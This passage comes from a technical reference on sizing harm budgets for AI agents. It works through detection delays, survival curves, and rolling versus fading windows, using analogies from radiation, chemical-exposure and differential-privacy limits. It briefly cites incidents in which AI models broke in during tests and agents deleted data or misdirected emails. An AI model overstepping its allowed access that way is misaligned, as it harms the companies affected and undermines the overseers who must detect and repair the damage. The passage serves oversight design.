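Harm from an agent may also go unnoticed for longer than the break-ins Mandiant investigates. An agent uses access that the company gave it, so tools that look for intruders may find nothing unusual. In this it is more like the North Korean IT workers than a criminal who breaks in. Mandiant's cases were also serious enough for someone to call in specialists. A company is unlikely to hire a consultant over one misdirected email, and the recipient may simply delete it.

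How long a harm goes unnoticed probably depends more on the kind of harm than on whether an agent caused it. People notice deletions and outages because they stop work, whereas a leaked file disrupts nothing at the company that leaked it. The delays at Anthropic show that harm can go unnoticed for several months even at a company with complete logs. They are not typical either, because a search of old records finds only harms that everyone had missed until then. Until a company has its own figures, 122 days is a safer assumption than 14 for disclosures and other harms that don't disrupt work.

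This table applies the formula to four of the delays, using the same cap for each. Each result is the maximum number of budgets an agent could spend before anyone reacts.

| Detection delay | 1-day window | 7-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median break-in, 2025) | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 72 days (false police tip) | 73 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 122 days (median for espionage, 2025) | 123 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
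| 182 days (shortest possible delay for the January incident) | 183 | 27 | 7 | 3 |

A longer window reduces the harm only if the cap doesn't grow with it. Suppose the company replaces the email agent's limit of ten messages a day with a limit of 300 in any 30 days, which allows the same average rate. Over a 72-day delay, the agent could use three budgets of 300 and send 900 messages, compared with 730 under the daily limit. If the cap stayed at ten for the whole 30 days, the total would be 30.

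### Measuring the delay at one's own company

For each known incident, the company can take the time of the harmful action from the agent's log and subtract it from the time when someone who could stop the agent learned of the action. The time of an automatic alert is not enough, because an alert that arrives on Saturday may go unread until Monday.

Such a list leaves out harms that nobody has found. On July 22, 2026, Anthropic knew of no break-ins by its models during these tests, but at least two, and possibly all four, of the incidents it later disclosed had already happened. Mandiant's median also covers only intrusions that someone discovered. The problem is worse for a new agent, whose record is too short to contain any long delays.

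The company can estimate what is missing by planting harmless test cases. For example, it could have the agent send 20 fake leaks to mailboxes the company controls, without warning the people who watch the agent. Suppose they find eight within a day, four more within a week and two more within a month, and never find the other six. The median delay for the 14 they found is a day or less. But of all 20 messages, 60% were still unnoticed after a day, 40% after a week and 30% after a month. These shares form a survival curve for how long harms stay unnoticed.

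Planted cases have their own weakness, because the result depends on how closely they resemble real harm. Staff will find a crude imitation sooner than a real leak, which makes the delay look too short. But real victims sometimes complain, and nobody complains when a planted message goes to a mailbox that the company controls. For mistakes that customers report quickly, such as a wrong price, the test will make the delay look too long.

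Even with a complete record, a company can be misled if it looks only at the median delay. Suppose it finds 90 out of 100 harms after one day, nine after 30 days and one after 200 days. The median is one day, which seems to suit a daily budget, but it would be the same if the ten slower cases had all taken years. By the formula, the agent could use up to two daily budgets before the company finds each of the 90 quick cases, or 180 in total. It could use 31 for each of the nine slower cases, or 279, and 201 for the slowest. The ten slow cases account for 480 of the 660 budgets, or 73%.

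Whoever sets the window should therefore use one of the longer delays on record, such as the time by which the company has found 95% of the harms, which is 30 days in this example. If there have been only a few incidents, the longest delay so far is a better guide than any percentage. In the test with 20 planted messages, staff never found 95% of them, so the company should assume that it may never notice a harm of that kind.

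### Noticing a harm in time to repair it

Many repairs have a deadline, such as the 48 hours that Railway allows for undoing a deletion. A repair is possible only if

*D* + *S* ≤ *R*

where *D* is the time until someone who can arrange the repair learns of the harm, *S* is the time they need to start the repair, and *R* is how long after the action the repair remains possible.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder of signed contracts at noon on March 1. The company makes a backup at 2 a.m. every night and keeps each one for 30 days. The last backup that contains the folder is from 2 a.m. on March 1, and the system erases it on March 31. If someone misses the contracts on March 20 and needs a day to arrange the restoration, the company gets them back and the harm lasts about 20 days. If nobody misses them until April 5, the company still has 30 working backups, but none contains the folder because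 they were all made after the deletion.

A daily budget would have stopped counting this deletion at midnight on March 1. Nobody could have known then whether the harm would last three weeks or forever, because that depended on when someone would next need a contract.

The company should apply the test to the deletions it is slow to notice, as well as to typical ones. If it notices half of all deletions within two days but takes more than 30 days to notice 10% of them, at least 10% will be permanent under this backup schedule, however fast it can restore a file. It can lower that share by keeping backups longer or checking for missing files more often. Otherwise, the charge for a deletion has to allow for at least a 10% chance that the loss is permanent.

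Harm often goes unnoticed longest in records that people rarely open. If a booking system is emptied, staff find out when customers arrive the next morning, as happened at the rental businesses that used PocketOS, but an archive of old contracts can be missing for a year before anyone needs it. A backup kept for 30 days may be ample for restoring the bookings, but it may be deleted long before anyone looks for the contracts.

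Logs expire too, and without them a company may be unable to tell what an agent did or whom to warn. Kutscher describes spying software that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90. By the time the companies found the intruder, they no longer had the records showing how it got in or everything it had reached. Losing an agent's log also makes clearance harder, because nobody can show that a repair covered all the damage. Anthropic found the January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. Under a 90-day limit, it would have erased them by May 1 at the latest.

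## Calculating a window or half-life from how long harm lasts

A company that has a survival curve for its agent's harms can calculate the most harm that could be outstanding at once under any window. It can also choose how much outstanding harm it will tolerate and calculate a window and a cap from that. The derivation below is this reference's own, but pharmacologists have long used the same arithmetic to predict how much of a drug builds up in a patient who takes a dose every day, and climate scientists use it for carbon dioxide in the air.

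### The covering condition

Suppose half of the harms from the email agent's risky messages end within 30 days, half of the rest end within the next 30 days, and so on. The *harm half-life* is then 30 days. Suppose also that the agent sent ten risky messages 60 days ago, ten 30 days ago and ten today. On average, harm remains from 2.5 of the oldest messages, five of the middle batch and all ten of today's, so outstanding harm is 17.5.

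The same sum works for any history of actions. Let *S*(*t*) be the survival curve, the share of harm still present at age *t*. Then

outstanding harm = sum of (each harm × *S* at its current age)

Climate scientists calculate the extra carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by adding up past emissions, each multiplied by the fraction still in the air, as Joos, Roth and colleagues do in *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions* (2013).

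The ledger is a weighted sum too. Let *K*(*t*) be the weight that the budget's rule gives to a charge of age *t*. For a 24-hour rolling window, *K* is 1 for a day and 0 after that. For a budget half-life of *H* days, *K*(*t*) is 2^(−*t*/*H*), which means 2 to the power of −*t*/*H*. For a lifetime budget, *K* is always 1. Then

ledger = sum of (each charge × *K* at its current age)

Each action adds one term to the ledger and one to outstanding harm. If the action's charge is at least as large as the harm it caused, and *K*(*t*) is at least *S*(*t*), its ledger term is at least as large as its harm term. If that holds for every action, the ledger is at least as large as outstanding harm. The budget keeps the ledger at or below the cap, so outstanding harm can't exceed the cap.

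The *covering condition* requires *K*(*t*) to be at least *S*(*t*) at every age. The table shows how four rules perform against harm with a 30-day half-life.

| Age of the action | Harm remaining | 24-hour rolling window | 90-day rolling window | 30-day half-life | Lifetime budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 98% | 0 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 30 days | 50% | 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
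| 90 days | 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 180 days | 1.6% | 0 | 0 | 1.6% | 100% |

The 30-day half-life matches the harm exactly, and the lifetime budget more than meets the condition. The 90-day window overcounts the harm for three months and then undercounts it, because an eighth of the harm remains when the charge drops out.

A rolling window meets the condition only if all the harm has ended by the time the charge leaves the ledger, as it has with a door code that expires the same evening. Harm that fades with a half-life never reaches zero, so every rolling window misses some of it, though a longer window misses less.

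### What builds up under a rolling window

Let the cap be *B* and the window *W* days. If we divide the past into blocks of *W* days, counting back from now, the agent can have used at most *B* in each block. *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking* (Jiang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to data networks, where a sender limited to *N* packets in any period of a given length can send at most 5*N* in five such periods.

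Harm from the latest block is at most fully present. Harm from the block before is at least *W* days old, so at most a share *S*(*W*) of it remains, and for the next block the share is at most *S*(2*W*). Outstanding harm is therefore at most

*B* × (1 + *S*(*W*) + *S*(2*W*) + *S*(3*W*) + …)

An agent reaches this level if it spends its whole cap at once every *W* days. When the harm has a half-life of *T* days, each term is 2^(−*W*/*T*) times the one before, and the series adds up to

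*B* / (1 − 2^(−*W*/*T*))

A fixed window can add one more *B*, because an agent can spend its full budget just before a reset and again just after. Some limits, such as Anthropic's request limits, refill steadily. Network engineers call this kind of limit a token bucket. Jiang proves that any traffic obeying a rolling limit also obeys a token bucket of the same size that refills at the same average rate. The reverse is not true, so the token bucket is slightly looser. Its worst case is *B* × (1 + 1.44 × *T*/*W*), which occurs when an agent spends steadily and then uses a full bucket at once.

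The table gives the worst case under each rule for a harm half-life of 30 days.

| Window | Rolling window | Token bucket | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 43.8*B* | 44.3*B* | 44.8*B* |
| 7 days | 6.7*B* | 7.2*B* | 7.7*B* |
| 30 days | 2*B* | 2.4*B* | 3*B* |
| 90 days | 1.14*B* | 1.5*B* | 2.14*B* |

With a cap of ten messages in any 24 hours, the email agent's ledger never goes above ten, but the harm from about 438 messages can be outstanding at once. The choice between a rolling and a fixed window hardly matters when the window is much shorter than the harm half-life. With a 90-day window, the worst case is nearly twice as bad if the window is fixed.

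Two published examples of how drugs build up under repeated doses agree with the formula. *Upholding or Breaking the Law of Superposition in Pharmacokinetics* (Yousef, Yáñez and colleagues, 2024) works through an imaginary drug with a half-life of four hours. It builds up to twice the level of a single dose when given every four hours, and to 1.33 times when given every eight. The formula gives the same figures for windows of one and two half-lives. For the diabetes drug semaglutide, which has a half-life of about a week, *Oral delivery of peptides and proteins* (Niazi, 2026) gives a build-up under daily doses of 10 to 15 times a single dose, and the formula gives 10.6.

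Niazi notes that a drug levels off after four to five half-lives, so harm with a 30-day half-life would take four to five months to level off. Suppose the company tests the email agent for a week with a cap of ten messages a day. At the end of the week, the harm from about 65 messages is outstanding, which is 15% of the eventual level. After a month it is at half that level. A short trial will therefore make a daily budget look far safer than it is, so the company has to calculate the final level instead of waiting to observe it.

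The calculation doesn't require a half-life. Any survival curve will do, including one drawn from a short list of incidents. In the earlier example of ten harms, eight ended within 20 days. Three of those eight remained after one day, two after two days, and only one from the third day to the nineteenth. For a 24-hour rolling window, the series is

1 + 3/8 + 2/8 + 17 × 1/8 = 3.75

so a daily cap of ten allows up to 37.5 units of outstanding harm. The single 20-day harm accounts for two-thirds of that. A seven-day window brings the worst case down to 1.25 times the cap, and a 20-day window meets the covering condition.

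If a company used the median of these eight harms, 16 hours, as the half-life, it would get 1.55 times the cap for the 24-hour window. That is less than half the true figure, which depends mostly on the slow cases, as it does with detection delays.

### What builds up in a fading budget

Suppose a budget has a half-life of *H* days and the agent keeps its ledger at the cap by using room as soon as it appears. The ledger fades by a fraction 0.69/*H* a day, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, so the agent can spend 0.69 × *B*/*H* a day. Outstanding harm fades by a fraction 0.69/*T* a day. It rises until the amount ending each day equals the amount the agent adds, which happens when

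outstanding harm = *B* × *T*/*H*

Outstanding harm can exceed the budget *B* if the budget's half-life is shorter than the harm's. If the harm has a 30-day half-life, outstanding harm can approach 30*B* with a budget half-life of one day, or 4.3*B* with seven days. With a budget half-life of 30 days, it can't exceed *B*.

With a still longer budget half-life, outstanding harm reaches *B* only right after a burst and stays well below it under steady use. If the budget's half-life is 90 days, steady use leaves only a third of *B* outstanding, so the company gives up two-thirds of the work it could safely have allowed.

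Outstanding harm peaks at 30*B* under a budget that fades with a one-day half-life, and at 43.8*B* under a one-day rolling window. The peaks differ almost entirely because the fading budget allows 0.69*B* a day and the rolling window allows *B*. If the company cut the rolling window's cap to 0.69*B*, outstanding harm would peak at about 30*B* there too.

### Making a short window safe with a small cap

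The calculations so far hold the cap fixed, but a company can also choose the window first and then find a cap that keeps outstanding harm within its tolerance. For a rolling window, that cap is the tolerance multiplied by 1 − 2^(−*W*/*T*).

Telecommunications engineers faced a similar problem in choosing among several rules for policing a sender's traffic. *Flow enforcement algorithms for ATM networks* compares four of them, including two sliding windows and a fading average, and suggests sizing them by a common measure so that they enforce equally. For an agent's budget, the natural common measure is the worst-case outstanding harm. Every rule in the next table keeps it at about 44 units when the harm half-life is 30 days.

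| Rule | Cap, which is also the largest burst | Units in 90 days of steady use |
|---|---|---|
| 1-day rolling window | 1 | 90 |
| 7-day rolling window | 6.5 | 84 |
| 30-day rolling window | 22 | 66 |
| 90-day rolling window | 38 | 38 |
| 30-day half-life | 44 | 91 |

A daily cap of one is therefore as safe as a 90-day cap of 38, and it lets the agent do more than twice as much. But it prevents bursts of activity. If the email agent has to send 20 customers' details to a courier in one afternoon, the daily cap spreads the job over 20 days. An action with a charge of two always needs a person's approval, even after a month in which the agent took no risks.

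The 90-day cap allows the afternoon's work. But if the agent uses all 38 units on the first day, it cannot take another risky action until day 90, even though half of the harm has ended by day 30.

The matched half-life has neither drawback, because it frees budget exactly as fast as harm ends. The agent can use 44 units at once, and 22 of them become available again after 30 days. With steady use, it can use about one unit a day, as it can under the daily cap.

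Raising the cap in proportion to a longer window makes the harm worse, as it also does when harm goes unnoticed. A cap of 90 in any 90 days allows 103 units of outstanding harm, compared with 44 under a cap of one a day.

### Harm that ends only when someone repairs it

A deleted file stays missing until somebody restores it, so *S*(*t*) is 1 until the repair and 0 afterward. A rolling window covers such harm if it is at least as long as detection and recovery together take in the slowest case.

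Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants add the same two quantities. A valve that should close in an emergency may be stuck for months before a scheduled test reveals the fault. Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* explains how the international standard for these systems calculates the average downtime from such a fault as a share of the interval between tests plus the repair time. For a single device, the share is half, because the fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests.

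The average duration is too short for a window, though, because the covering condition must also hold for harm that begins just after a review. Suppose the company reviews the agent's log every 30 days and repairs any harm it finds within two days. A harm then lasts 17 days on average and 32 at most. With a 32-day rolling window and a cap of ten units, no more than ten units are ever outstanding, and the agent can use about 28 units in 90 days.

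If the company reviews the log every week instead, the longest persistence falls to nine days. A nine-day window then gives the same protection with the same cap, and the agent can use 100 units in 90 days, up from 28 units. Halving the repair time while keeping monthly reviews would raise the total only to 29. Faster detection allows far more work here because most of the persistence is the time before the harm is detected.

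The calculation assumes that each review finds everything. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, consider the same assumption about industrial tests overly optimistic for many applications. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, gives a formula in *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* that treats faults that tests can find separately from faults they miss. On average, the first kind lasts half the test interval and the second lasts half the system's lifetime, since nothing reveals it before the system is retired.

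Applied to an agent that runs for three years, with a monthly review that catches 90% of harms, the formula gives an average time unnoticed of

0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 547.5 = 68 days

The missed tenth accounts for 80% of that average. Weekly reviews would reduce the average only to 58 days, because they would still miss the same tenth. Once reviews are reasonably frequent, the company gains more by catching more kinds of harm than by reviewing more often. Until its reviews can do that, it should treat the harm they miss as permanent.

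### Harm that never ends

If nobody can undo a disclosure, *S*(*t*) never falls below the share of harm that is permanent. Every term in the series 1 + *S*(*W*) + *S*(2*W*) + … is then at least as large as that share, so the sum grows without limit, and a longer window only slows the growth. A window as long as the agent's whole service would avoid this problem, but it would be the same as a lifetime budget.

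Suppose the agent causes five units of harm a day, of which 20% is permanent and the rest has a 30-day half-life.

| Day | Permanent harm | Fading harm | Total outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 88 | 118 |
| 90 | 90 | 153 | 243 |
| 180 | 180 | 172 | 352 |
| 360 | 360 | 175 | 535 |

The fading harm levels off at about 175 units, while the permanent harm keeps rising by one unit a day. After 180 days, the permanent harm is 180 units, more than half of the total. A daily ledger would never show more than five units. A ledger in which every charge fades with a 30-day half-life would track the total more closely at first, but it would level off at about 219 units, which the true total passes before day 90.

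The remedy is to split each charge in the same proportions as the harm. If a share *p* is permanent, the survival curve is

*S*(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Joos and colleagues describe how much released carbon dioxide stays in the air with a curve of this form, which has a permanent fraction plus several parts that fade at different speeds. In their models, about a quarter of a large release is still in the air after a thousand years.

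In the example, an action with a charge of five adds one unit to a lifetime ledger and four to a ledger with a 30-day half-life. Each ledger has its own cap, and the action goes ahead only if both have room. Outstanding harm can't exceed the sum of the two caps. If the cap is 60 on the lifetime ledger and 180 on the other, an agent that takes one such action a day must stop after 60 days, because the lifetime ledger is full and its charges never fade. The 30-day ledger then stands at 131, still well below its cap.

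One ledger could hold both parts of the charge and still meet the covering condition. But the permanent part would slowly use up the budget, and the agent would have to stop more and more often without the staff knowing why. Allen, Peters and colleagues (2022) make a related case about climate targets in *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets*. Most targets combine long-lived gases such as carbon dioxide with short-lived ones such as methane in a single total. Allen and colleagues show that the effect on temperature can't be calculated from that total alone, and they ask governments and companies to state the two parts separately.

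The permanent share of a harm depends on the chance of detecting it in time and the chance of then repairing it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* multiplies these two chances to get the chance of recovery, then multiplies the size of the harm by 1 minus that chance. If the company notices 90% of deletions before the backup expires and can restore 80% of those, it recovers 72% of all deletions. The other 28% are permanent, so 28% of each charge belongs in the lifetime ledger.

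A charge like Mohammadi's already excludes whatever the company can recover, so all of it is permanent and belongs in the lifetime ledger. If the charge also faded over time, the budget would subtract the same recovery twice.

### When the assumptions fail

The bound on outstanding harm depends on correct charges, independent harms and known survival curves.

If every charge is half the true harm, outstanding harm can reach twice the calculated level under every rule. Mohammadi therefore distinguishes a limit on declared charges, which the ledger always enforces, from a limit on actual losses, which holds only to the extent that the charges are accurate.

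Independence means that each harm lasts as long as it would if it were the only one. This assumption often fails when harms need repair, because the people who repair them can handle only so many at a time. Suppose a team can repair five harms a day and the agent causes six. The backlog grows by one a day, so each new harm waits longer for repair than the last, and there is no fixed survival curve to put into the formula.

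Drugs can behave the same way when the liver reaches its capacity. Under the simple arithmetic, once the drug level has settled, a patient's exposure between two doses equals the total exposure from a single dose. Yousef and colleagues cite measurements of the heart drug verapamil in which the exposure between doses was 2.5 times the single-dose total. A company can guard against a similar buildup of harm by setting the cap so that the agent never causes more repairable harm in a day than the team can repair.

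A shared cause can also make many harms last longer. If the backup system fails, every deletion that depended on it becomes permanent on the same day. In Mohammadi's simulation, a shock that made recovery less likely for all purchases at once pushed 59% of runs over the limit while the ledger still looked safe. An attacker can cause this deliberately. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* points out that a capable attacker suppresses logs and tries to outpace the repair, so recovery is least likely when the damage is greatest. Survival curves from ordinary weeks will therefore underestimate how long harm lasts during such failures and attacks.

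Actions can also cause more harm together than the sum of the harm each would cause alone. One message might reveal customers' names and account numbers, and another their account numbers and diagnoses. Anyone who has both can match each diagnosis to a name. A charge calculated for each message separately can't correctly account for the harm the two cause together.

Mistakes about the survival curve affect some rules more than others. Suppose the company sets its budget to keep outstanding harm at 44 units, believing that the harm half-life is 30 days when it is really 60. Outstanding harm then rises toward 88 units under the matched half-life and reaches 87 under the daily cap of one. It reaches only 59 under the 90-day cap of 38, because that rule counts every charge in full for 90 days whatever the half-life is. A company with few records therefore has a good reason to choose a long window,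 even though it permits less work.

Even a correct survival curve gives only the average number of harms outstanding. Under the daily cap of one, with one-unit harms that end independently, that average settles at about 44, but on roughly one day in twenty the number is below 35 or above 53. If 44 is a hard limit, the cap has to be lower than one a day.

The average is least useful for rare, large harms. If a 50-unit leak has an even chance of ending within 30 days, then on day 30 the company has either 50 units outstanding or none, and a ledger that shows 25 is wrong in both cases. A charge of that size should stay in the ledger in full until somebody has checked that the harm has ended.

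## How radiation, chemical, privacy and bank-risk limits set their windows

Four older fields also limit something that builds up: radiation dose, chemicals in a worker's body, private information in published statistics, and a bank's exposure to falling prices. What builds up can last for minutes or a lifetime, and the windows range from 15 minutes to a whole career. Some windows match how long the effect lasts, but others don't, usually because a matching window would have stopped useful work.

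### Radiation: a yearly limit worked out from a lifetime total

Radiation workers' doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that weights radiation by the biological harm it can do. Most people receive two or three mSv a year from natural sources. At the doses common in workplaces, the main concern is cancer, which may appear decades later. Regulators assume that every dose permanently raises a person's cancer risk in proportion to its size.

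The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, derived its yearly dose limit for workers from a lifetime total. According to the Health Physics Society, an association of radiation safety specialists, the ICRP considered several possible totals for a full working life and judged about 1,000 mSv to be tolerable, which comes to 20 mSv a year for 50 years. The ICRP averages the 20 mSv over defined five-year periods and caps any single year at 50 mSv. Japan's Ministry of the Environment states the five-year limit as a total of 100 mSv.

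The five-year average lets a worker do a high-dose job one year and offset it with lower doses later, while the ceiling stops anyone from taking all 100 mSv in one year. Like any fixed window, the five-year period still allows high doses to cluster around the boundary between periods. A worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and in each of the first two years of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years, compared with 80 mSv at the average rate.

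Both windows fall far short of the covering condition, since the harm outlasts them. The rule still limits the lifetime total because careers end. Hardly anyone works more than ten five-year periods, which at 100 mSv each add up to 1,000 mSv. The window only controls how quickly the dose can build up, and the cap comes from dividing a tolerable total by a known number of windows. A looser cap allows a much higher total. The American Nuclear Society's *Deep Space* gives the US limit for nuclear workers as 50 mSv a year, and US rules have no five-year average, so a worker who reached that limit every year for 50 years would receive 2,500 mSv.

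The ICRP also has separate limits for parts of the body. According to ICRP's *Dose limits*, a worker's skin may receive up to 500 mSv in a year, while the lens of the eye has the same 20 and 50 mSv limits as the whole body. A worker can therefore exceed the limit for the eye even when their whole-body dose is low.

Japan's Ministry of the Environment stresses that employers must keep reducing radiation doses even when they are already below the limit. The worst-case calculations for an agent's budget instead assume that the agent uses its whole allowance in every window.

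### Radiation: a career limit for astronauts

NASA's *Radiation Protection Technical Brief* (2023) requires an astronaut's total radiation dose from spaceflight to stay below 600 mSv over a whole career, regardless of age or sex. A long mission can expose an astronaut to many years' worth of the dose allowed for a ground worker, so a yearly limit would either forbid the mission or be too high to protect anyone.

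An astronaut's career radiation limit is a lifetime budget that never resets. No treatment removes a past dose, and time on the ground doesn't restore the allowance. This suits damage that is treated as permanent, because the recorded dose and the harm both remain after each flight. Capping the lifetime dose with a yearly limit would require an assumption about how many years an astronaut will fly, but a career limit caps it however the missions are spaced.

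The limit has changed several times. *Radiation protection guidelines for space missions* describes a proposal to replace a single career limit of 4,000 mSv with limits ranging from 1,000 mSv for a 24-year-old woman to 4,000 mSv for a 55-year-old man. Age matters because cancer has more years to develop in a younger person. NASA later limited the risk itself. According to the National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021), planned exposure could not carry more than a 3% risk of death from radiation-induced cancer, at a 95% confidence level, so NASA had to compare the limit with a cautious upper estimate of the risk instead of its best estimate.

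The present figure also starts from a risk of 3%. According to AIHA (2021), an association for workplace health specialists, NASA calculated the average estimated risk for the most susceptible astronaut, a 35-year-old woman, and converted it into a dose limit for everyone. Critics mainly objected that the older approach was unfair. Woloschak, a professor of radiation oncology, said in Healio's *New NASA radiation exposure limit would bring equality to female, male astronauts* (2021) that limits based on each person's own risk might have kept women off missions to Mars. The single limit avoids that, but it also stops a 55-year-old man at a dose that is less dangerous to him than to a 35-year-old woman.

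These revisions lowered the cap for the oldest men from 4,000 mSv to 600 mSv. The career window did not change, because nobody disputed that the dose should count for life.

### Workplace chemicals: limits for a shift and for 15 minutes

Most limits on chemicals in workplace air apply to the average over an eight-hour day. Some substances also have a 15-minute limit, which restricts short bursts of exposure that the eight-hour limit alone would allow. US rules limit benzene to an average of 1 part per million (ppm) over eight hours and 5 ppm over any 15 minutes.

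The amount of a chemical that stays in a worker's body, often called the body burden, rises during a shift and falls afterward at a speed that depends on the substance's half-life. Roach argued in *A More Rational Basis for Air Sampling Programs* (1966) that the time over which exposure is averaged should follow this half-life. Rappaport later developed the argument by showing how the body smooths out changes in the air. A short peak in the air produces a peak in the body if the substance leaves within minutes, so only a short averaging time will catch it. For a substance that stays for months, an hour's peak hardly changes the burden, and the long-run average matters more.

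The eight-hour window does not account for this difference because it is based on the length of a normal shift. *Application of occupational exposure limits to unusual work schedules* (Hickey and Reist, 1977) gives the example of a worker who breathes a substance with a four-hour half-life for half an hour and clean air for the rest of the shift. An eight-hour average would permit 16 times the usual concentration, because half an hour is a sixteenth of the shift. But the amount in the body would reach its usual peak at only nine times the usual concentration. During a steady eight-hour exposure, some of the substance leaves the body before the shift ends, whereas almost all of a short burst is still in the body when the burst ends.

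The same is true of an agent's budget. Ten charges spread over a window leave less harm at the end than ten made in the last minute, even though both sets count equally against the budget.

### Adjusting a chemical limit for longer shifts

US workplace chemical limits assume an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week. ESTA's *TWA Limit Adjustments for Long Exposures* notes that the regulations don't cover longer shifts, which give the body more time to take in a substance and less time to clear it. Safety specialists therefore lower the limit for these shifts. Hickey and Reist do this by finding the concentration at which the peak amount in the body over the week is the same as in a normal week.

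Suppose a solvent has an exposure limit of 100 ppm and a half-life in the body of 12 hours, and a factory changes from five 8-hour shifts a week to three 12-hour shifts. If someone breathed the solvent continuously at 100 ppm, the amount in their body would level off at a maximum, which we can call 100%.

On the normal schedule, one shift brings the burden to 37%. A quarter of that remains 24 hours later, when the second shift ends, so the second day's peak is 37 + 9 = 46%. The later peaks are 48.6%, 49.1% and 49.3%. On the new schedule, a 12-hour shift brings the burden to 50%, and the next two peaks are 62.5% and 65.6%. To bring the highest peak back to 49.3%, the factory must multiply the limit by 49.3/65.6, or 0.75, which gives a new limit of 75 ppm.

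For a half-life of *T* hours, the factor for three 12-hour shifts is

[(1 − 2^(−8/*T*)) × (1 − 2^(−120/*T*))] / [(1 − 2^(−12/*T*)) × (1 − 2^(−72/*T*))]

The 120 and 72 are the hours in five and three days. The next table gives the factor for four half-lives.

| Half-life in the body | Factor for three 12-hour shifts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.00 | The burden reaches its maximum within either shift |
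| 12 hours | 0.75 | Longer shifts raise the peak, and part of it carries over |
| 1 week | 1.02 | Total weekly hours matter more than the length of each shift |
| 6 weeks | 1.09 | The new week has 36 hours of exposure instead of 40 |

The adjustment matters most when the half-life is about as long as the shift. Similarly, the Health Council of the Netherlands, in *Adjustment of occupational exposure limits in case of unusual work schedules* (2001), considered adjustment unnecessary for half-lives under three hours and possibly unnecessary above 400 hours. It put carcinogens in the second group because their danger depends on total exposure over many months, which an unusual schedule hardly changes. In practice, a factor above 1 doesn't permit a higher limit. According to eLCOSH, an online library on construction safety, employers may lower a limit for long exposure but may never raise it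 for short exposure.

Brief and Scala had proposed a simpler rule in 1975 that needs no half-life. For a shift of *h* hours, it multiplies the limit by

(8/*h*) × (24 − *h*)/16

The first part accounts for the longer exposure and the second for the shorter recovery. A 12-hour shift gives 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.5, so the solvent's limit would fall to 50 ppm instead of 75.

The rule's critics object that it reduces every limit equally, even for substances that need no reduction. Its supporters value its simplicity and caution, and Firth and Drolet (2013) report that Australia recommends it for those reasons. Firth and Drolet also report a proposal to let employers choose a model from Québec instead, which sorts substances into categories before adjusting their limits. Lavoie, quoted in Canadian Occupational Safety, says that the less employers know about a substance, the more restrictive the model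 they should use.

Hickey and Reist's model treats the body as one well-mixed container, although fat, blood and lungs clear substances at different speeds. A published half-life may average several of these speeds, and Hickey and Reist warn against using such an average when the speeds differ widely.

Their model agreed well with measurements, though. Volunteers breathing carbon monoxide reached the same burden after 8 hours at 100 ppm, 2.6 hours at 200 ppm and 0.9 hours at 494 ppm. The model had predicted 100, 200 and 490 ppm for those times. Only a few such comparisons existed, and Hickey and Reist called for many more.

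### Privacy: losses that never fade and budgets that renew

Differential privacy limits what published statistics can reveal about any one person. An organization adds random noise to its results so that they would be almost as likely without that person's data. With a *privacy loss* of ε (epsilon), no result is more than *e*^ε times as likely with the person's data as without it. A loss of 1 allows a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. A loss of 16 guarantees very little, because it allows a factor of nearly nine million.

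Privacy losses from separate publications add up. Two publications with a loss of 1 each have a combined loss of at most 2, whether they appear a day or a decade apart, because readers can keep the first and compare it with the second. The covering condition therefore requires a lifetime budget, but many systems renew the budget regularly.

Apple was an early example. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined the software that sent Apple noisy reports on how people used its products. Each item, such as an emoji, had a loss of only 1 or 2. The daily allowance for the four uses that Apple had announced was much larger:

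| Use | Loss per item | Items added to the budget each day | Loss allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

At that rate, the permitted total would reach 480 after 30 days and 5,840 after a year. The links feature did not yet seem to work on Macs, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On iPhones, it was 14.

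Unused allowance also carried over without limit. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days built up a budget of 20. If that person then typed 20 emoji in one day, two in each of ten languages, the software would send ten in the next report and ten the day after. All 20 units of privacy loss would come from one day's typing. So the design limited neither what Apple could learn about a single day nor the lifetime total.

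Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called a loss of 14 per day "relatively pointless" as a safeguard, 9to5Mac reported. Access Now, a digital rights group, also criticized the refilling budgets, though it praised Apple for making related measurements share one budget. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*, Apple disputed many of the findings, and Google described a lifetime ceiling of 8 to 9 for a similar system in its Chrome browser. Tang and colleagues acknowledged that Apple's reports carried no user or device identifier. The totals leave out this protection, which might make it harder to combine one person's reports. The researchers asked Apple to set sensible defaults for both the daily loss and the lifetime loss of a device.

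### Weekly renewal in web advertising

W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft web standard, has the most detailed current rules for renewal. It lets advertisers measure which ads lead to sales without tracking individuals. The browser keeps a private record of the ads a person has seen. When the person buys something, the shop's site receives an encrypted report, and a separate service combines many such reports and adds noise.

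Each site has a privacy budget for each week. When a site asks about ads a person saw, the browser uses the budget for the week the person saw them, not the week the site asks. Suppose someone sees a shoe shop's ads in weeks 1 and 3 and buys shoes in week 4. The browser deducts the privacy loss from the shop's budgets for weeks 1 and 3. If the shop has already used up its week 1 budget, the report leaves out that week's ads, even if the shop still has budget for week 4.

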